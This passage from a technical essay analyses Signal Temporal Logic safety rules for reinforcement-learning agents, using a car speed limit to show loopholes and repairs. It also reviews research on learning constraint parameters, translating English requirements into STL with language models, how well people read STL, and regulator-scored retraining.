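G[0,K](v ≤ L + 5)

This caps the speed at 35 m/s. The constraint is state-wise, so the agent needs no extra memory for it. The window should run to K + 5, because a burst that starts just before step K can continue after it.

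The ceiling does almost nothing about repeated bursts. To limit those, the designer can require each return to last for ten readings:

G[0,K]( v > L → F[0,5] G[0,9](v ≤ L) )

Suppose a burst starts at step s. Ten consecutive legal readings must begin by step s + 5, so at most five readings above L can come before them. The next burst can't start until those ten readings are over, so at most five in every fifteen readings, or one third, are above L.

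| Rule | Fastest repeating pattern | Share above 30 | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 33, 36, 36, 34, 32, 30 | 83% | 33.5 m/s |
| φ with the ceiling | 33, 35, 35, 34, 32, 30 | 83% | 33.2 m/s |
| Lasting return with the ceiling | 33, 35, 35, 34, 32, then ten at 30 | 33% | 31.3 m/s |

The repair has a trap. In φ, the condition v > L was redundant, and dropping it gave a convenient short form. Here, dropping it gives

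G[0,K] F[0,5] G[0,9](v ≤ L)

which bans all speeding from step 5 onwards. To see why, take a reading above L at step 20. At step 15, the formula requires a legal stretch of ten readings that begins between steps 15 and 20, and every such stretch includes step 20. A designer who carried the old shortcut over to the new rule would remove the bursts that the rule exists to permit.

Chen and colleagues prefer a stricter version, in which the *first* return has to last. For the car, this would be

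G[0,K]( v > L → (v > L) U[0,5] G[0,9](v ≤ L) )

This needs a definition of "until", like theirs, that doesn't require the first condition at the final step. The two repairs give different results for a car with readings of 31, 29, 31, 29, 31 and then 29 from there on. The first repair accepts it, because a lasting return begins within five steps. The stricter one rejects it, because the first return lasted only one reading. The stricter rule also needs less memory, 16 values instead of 22, because it doesn't have to track returns that don't last.

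Chen and colleagues say that putting G in front of their "until" formula enforces it for every recovery. Taken literally, without "v > L →", the resulting formula has the same flaw as the short form. It is false at the last legal reading before a burst because it requires the legal stretch to continue.

### What a budget adds

Even the repaired rule allows 1,200 speeding readings on a trip of 3,600. A designer who wants at most 60 can set a cumulative budget of 60, with an undiscounted cost of 1 for each reading above 30.

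The budget limits the number of bursts, but it works best alongside the repaired formula, which spreads them out. On its own, the budget would let the car use all 60 readings in a single burst. With the original φ, it would still allow twelve bursts of five with one legal reading between them, so the car could speed almost continuously for 71 readings.

An ordinary CMDP budget limits only the average penalty across trips. To limit the penalty on every trip, the agent's state needs a running total of the penalty as well as the memory for the formula. The designer could also make the penalty proportional to the excess, so that with a limit of 30, a reading of 35 is penalized five times as much as a reading of 31.

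### Between the readings

φ judges readings, and the car keeps moving between them. In the pattern 33, 36, 36, 34, 32, 30, the speed may touch 30 only for an instant. Counted by readings, the car is above the limit 83% of the time, but counted by the clock it is above the limit practically all the time. Chen and colleagues treat each reading as if it held until the next one, which would credit this car with a full second at 30 in every six.

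Sampling makes F harder to satisfy and G easier, because a legal dip between two readings doesn't count towards F and a brief excess doesn't count against G. The designer can use known limits on acceleration to calculate how large an excess G can miss. With one reading per second, a car that can gain 3 m/s per second and lose 2 can speed up for 0.4 seconds and brake for 0.6, so its speed can peak 1.2 m/s above two identical readings. To keep the true speed at or below 35 m/s at all times, the ceiling on the readings has to be 33.8 m/s.

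The time bounds count steps, so changing the length of a step changes the rule. If an engineer switches from one reading per second to ten without changing the formula, the car has half a second to slow down instead of five seconds. The window should then be F[0,50]. With a two-second step, no window gives exactly five seconds, so the engineer must choose between four and six.

Faster sampling also makes the loophole worse. With F[0,50], the car can be above the limit for 50 readings and at it for one, which puts 98% of its readings above. The lasting return avoids this problem because its ten seconds become 100 readings, written G[0,99], so the share above the limit stays at one third.

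### Trips that end too early

Suppose a trip ends on the car's third reading above 30. The deadline hasn't passed, so φ is neither kept nor broken, but the learning algorithm may still need a verdict. The convention for choosing that verdict affects what the agent learns.

| Convention | Verdict on this trip | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it undecided | none | learns nothing from the last burst |
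| Count open deadlines as met | kept | can escape a deadline by ending the trip |
| Count open deadlines as missed | broken | must be within the limit whenever a trip might end |
| Assume that the last reading continues | broken | the same for φ, but more lenient for the lasting return |
| Continue the simulation until the formula is decided | depends on what the car does | faces the real rule, at the cost of extra steps |

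The second convention is the most dangerous because a crash that ends the trip also cancels the deadline, so the formula gives the agent no reason to avoid crashing in the middle of a burst. The last convention is usually the best in a simulator, but it doesn't work after a crash.

The fourth convention treats the repaired rule differently from φ. If a trip ends four readings into a lasting return, copying the last reading completes the return, so the trip passes. The trip would fail if open deadlines were counted as missed.

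Chen and colleagues mix conventions when they score unfinished recordings. If a signal hasn't recovered by the end of the recording, they count that point as both the moment it recovers and the moment the recovery ends. A car that is still speeding at that point therefore gets credit for a quick recovery but none for how long it lasts.

### Learning the numbers from labelled trips

The designer may know the form of the rule but not its numbers. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a template with blanks, such as "the speed never exceeds c", and learn the blanks and the policy together. They begin with ten trajectories labelled safe and ten labelled unsafe, then alternate between two levels:

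1. The upper level looks for values that make the formula agree with the labels. It minimises the average of two error rates, the share of safe trajectories that the formula rejects and the share of unsafe ones that it accepts. If those shares are 10% and 20%, the score is 15%.
2. The lower level trains a policy under the resulting formula. It uses TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier, a cost of 1 for each step that violates the formula, and a budget of zero.

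A human expert then labels 50 trajectories from the new policy, which are added to the data for the next round. The process stops when enough of the new trajectories are safe, more than 90% in two tasks and 75% in the third.

The upper level uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the blanks and tries the values with the greatest expected improvement. Repeated labelling matters because each policy goes up to the limit set by the current formula. If that limit is too high, the policy produces trajectories just above the true limit, and these are the examples needed to correct the formula.

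Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three simulated tasks: circling between two boundaries, reaching goals among eight hazards, and running with HalfCheetah under a speed limit. It needed 9, 17 and 6 rounds on average, or about 450, 850 and 300 new labels. The table gives the reward per episode, followed by the cost.

| Task | No constraint | True limits known | Limits learned |
|---|---|---|---|
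| Circle | 111.3, cost 390.3 | 54.9, cost 1.41 | 57.0, cost 8.39 |
| Goals and hazards | 28.2, cost 48.8 | 11.5, cost 4.9 | 16.5, cost 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,371, cost 957.6 | 2,676, cost 1.67 | 2,115, cost 0.62 |

The learned limits prevented most violations in two tasks but only half in the task with hazards. According to the text, the method reached zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks, which doesn't match these results.

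The hazards were the hardest case, with 16 coordinates to learn. One learned hazard centre was 0.6 units from the true one, which is more than the hazard's radius of 0.4. For HalfCheetah, the learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true one 3.21, yet the learned formula classified every labelled trajectory correctly, so no labelled run had a top speed between the two values. Labels can narrow a speed limit only to the gap between the fastest safe run and the slowest unsafe one.

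All three tasks use standing limits with no time bounds, which an ordinary state-wise cost can already express, so the experiments don't show that the method can learn a deadline. Learning a limit and a deadline together is harder because one can substitute for the other in fitting the labels. For example, if the safe trips contain bursts of up to five readings at 31 and the unsafe ones contain eight readings at 34, both φ and a plain cap at 33 fit the labels.

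An automatic oracle also replaced the human expert. It labelled each trajectory by applying the true formula, so its labels had none of the errors or inconsistencies that a person would introduce when labelling hundreds of trajectories.

Better labels can't fix a template that has a loophole. A person would probably accept a trip with one burst of five readings at 31 and reject a trip that repeats the burst all day. No choice of limit and deadline in φ's template can separate the two, so the error rate would stay above zero however long the search ran. The designer could at least tell from this that the template is missing something.

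### Translating from English

A language model can also write formulas by translating written requirements. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the small model LLaMA 3-8B on pairs of English sentences and STL formulas, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. Four reward models score each formula on whether it has the right conditions, whether it matches the English when translated back, whether its length is about right, and how closely it resembles the reference formula.

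The table gives the share of formulas that matched the reference exactly on two test sets.

| Translator | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| LLaMA 3-8B, fine-tuned only | 49.6% | 28.5% |
| RESTL | 68.4% | 59.9% |

In one error they report, the model that was only fine-tuned mistranslated the word "remains". The requirement said that a signal "remains less than 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later". The model wrote F[1,3], which requires the signal to be below 0.3 for at least one moment in that interval, instead of G[1,3], which requires it to be below 0.3 throughout.

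The same slip would make the repaired speed rule weaker than the original. Suppose the designer wants the speed to return to 30 within five steps and remain there for ten readings, but writes F instead of G. The requirement becomes F[0,5]F[0,9](v ≤ L), which is the same as F[0,14](v ≤ L), so the car could speed for 14 readings in a row.

*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy on DeepSTL to 81.4% with a model of 4 billion parameters, compared with 66.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51.5% for GPT-5.4. On the paper's own harder test set, which includes physical units and arithmetic, the small model matched the reference on 51% of English requirements and Claude Opus 4.7 on 26%. When people judged 100 sampled translations by meaning, both models scored 53%, so the small model's lead came mostly from writing formulas in the expected form.

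Exact matching would also mark two of φ's three equivalent forms as wrong. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting a translation as correct if it is logically equivalent to the reference, but its translator covers only LTL, not STL.

One of the failures that Ye and colleagues describe involves a rule much like φ with a ceiling. An antenna's pitch had to stay under 1.2 degrees for 120 seconds, and whenever it exceeded 0.8 it had to fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. Their model put the second part outside the G. For the car, the same mistake would give

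G[0,K](v ≤ 35) ∧ ( v > 30 → F[0,5](v ≤ 30) )

The recovery rule now applies only at step 0, so a car that starts at 29 can drive at 35 for the rest of the trip.

Some requirements are unclear before anyone translates them. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for missing numbers and double meanings and asks the user about them. In human evaluations, the system clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. But in the paper's main worked example, the final formula wrongly starts a 30-second period at time 0, even after the user explains that the period starts when a signal first exceeds 0.2, at some point between 10 and 150 seconds.

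The speed rule might not raise any questions, because its English version includes all its numbers and has only one meaning. But the designer didn't think to say how long the car should stay within the limit.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes checking a translation as circular, because it requires a correct formal version to compare the translation with.

### Can people spot a bad formula?

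People can't reliably catch these errors by reading the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether STL rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. On average, 45% of their answers were correct. When a rule allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

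Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether active learning would help. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who used active learning, with or without feedback, and people who didn't.

A rule that leaves room for a loss has the same kind of problem as φ's loophole, because it permits something its author would reject. Running the formula on invented trips is a more practical check than reading it. The five-out-of-six pattern takes a minute to write down, and evaluating φ on it exposes the problem immediately.

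### Using the scores to revise the training

A designer can also check how a trained agent behaves under the rule and then change its reward. In *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025), people acting as regulators write the STL rules by hand and score 100 runs of a trained agent. The designers use the scores to adjust the reward and retrain the agent, and the regulators score it again. The regulators don't need access to the agent's internals.

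Sanano and colleagues tried one such cycle on a driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and another on the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The table shows the share of runs that followed each rule.

| Agent | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Driver | after leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Driver | finish a lap in 1,100 steps | 86% | 100% |
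| Robot | after a sharp turn, turn gently again within 50 steps, and keep doing so | 9% | 36% |
| Robot | reach the goal in 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot | after coming close to an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

For the driver, the designers raised the penalty for long periods off the track, added a penalty for speeding, and relaxed the one for slow laps. The last change was necessary because pressure to finish quickly conflicted with the speed limit.

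The track rule has the same form as φ and the same loophole. A driver could satisfy it by repeatedly spending 60 steps off the track and one step on it, which would leave the driver off the track 98% of the time. Sanano and colleagues' plots show the retrained driver following the track more closely, but the 99% figure alone doesn't establish that.

The robot's turning rule, F[0,50]G[0,5], has the same form as the repaired speed rule but is much weaker, because the robot may turn sharply for 50 steps and then has to turn gently for only six. It can therefore turn sharply 89% of the time. A rule of this form closes the loophole only if the required period of compliance is long compared with the deadline.

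The track rule's scores also probably didn't distinguish a driver who returned slightly late from one who never returned. The total over 100 runs rose from −1,740 to 80, while the worst score stayed at −19. Both totals are exactly what we would get if every run that kept the rule scored 1 and every other run scored −19, since 8 − 92 × 19 = −1,740 and 99 − 19 = 80. With that scoring, the worst score could improve only if every run kept the rule.

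The results also don't show how much the scores helped, because Sanano and colleagues didn't compare their agents with ones that had the same extra training but kept the original reward. The missing comparison matters most for the robot, which they describe as poorly trained after its first 500 episodes. The second round gave it a few hundred more, which might have improved its driving even without the new reward.
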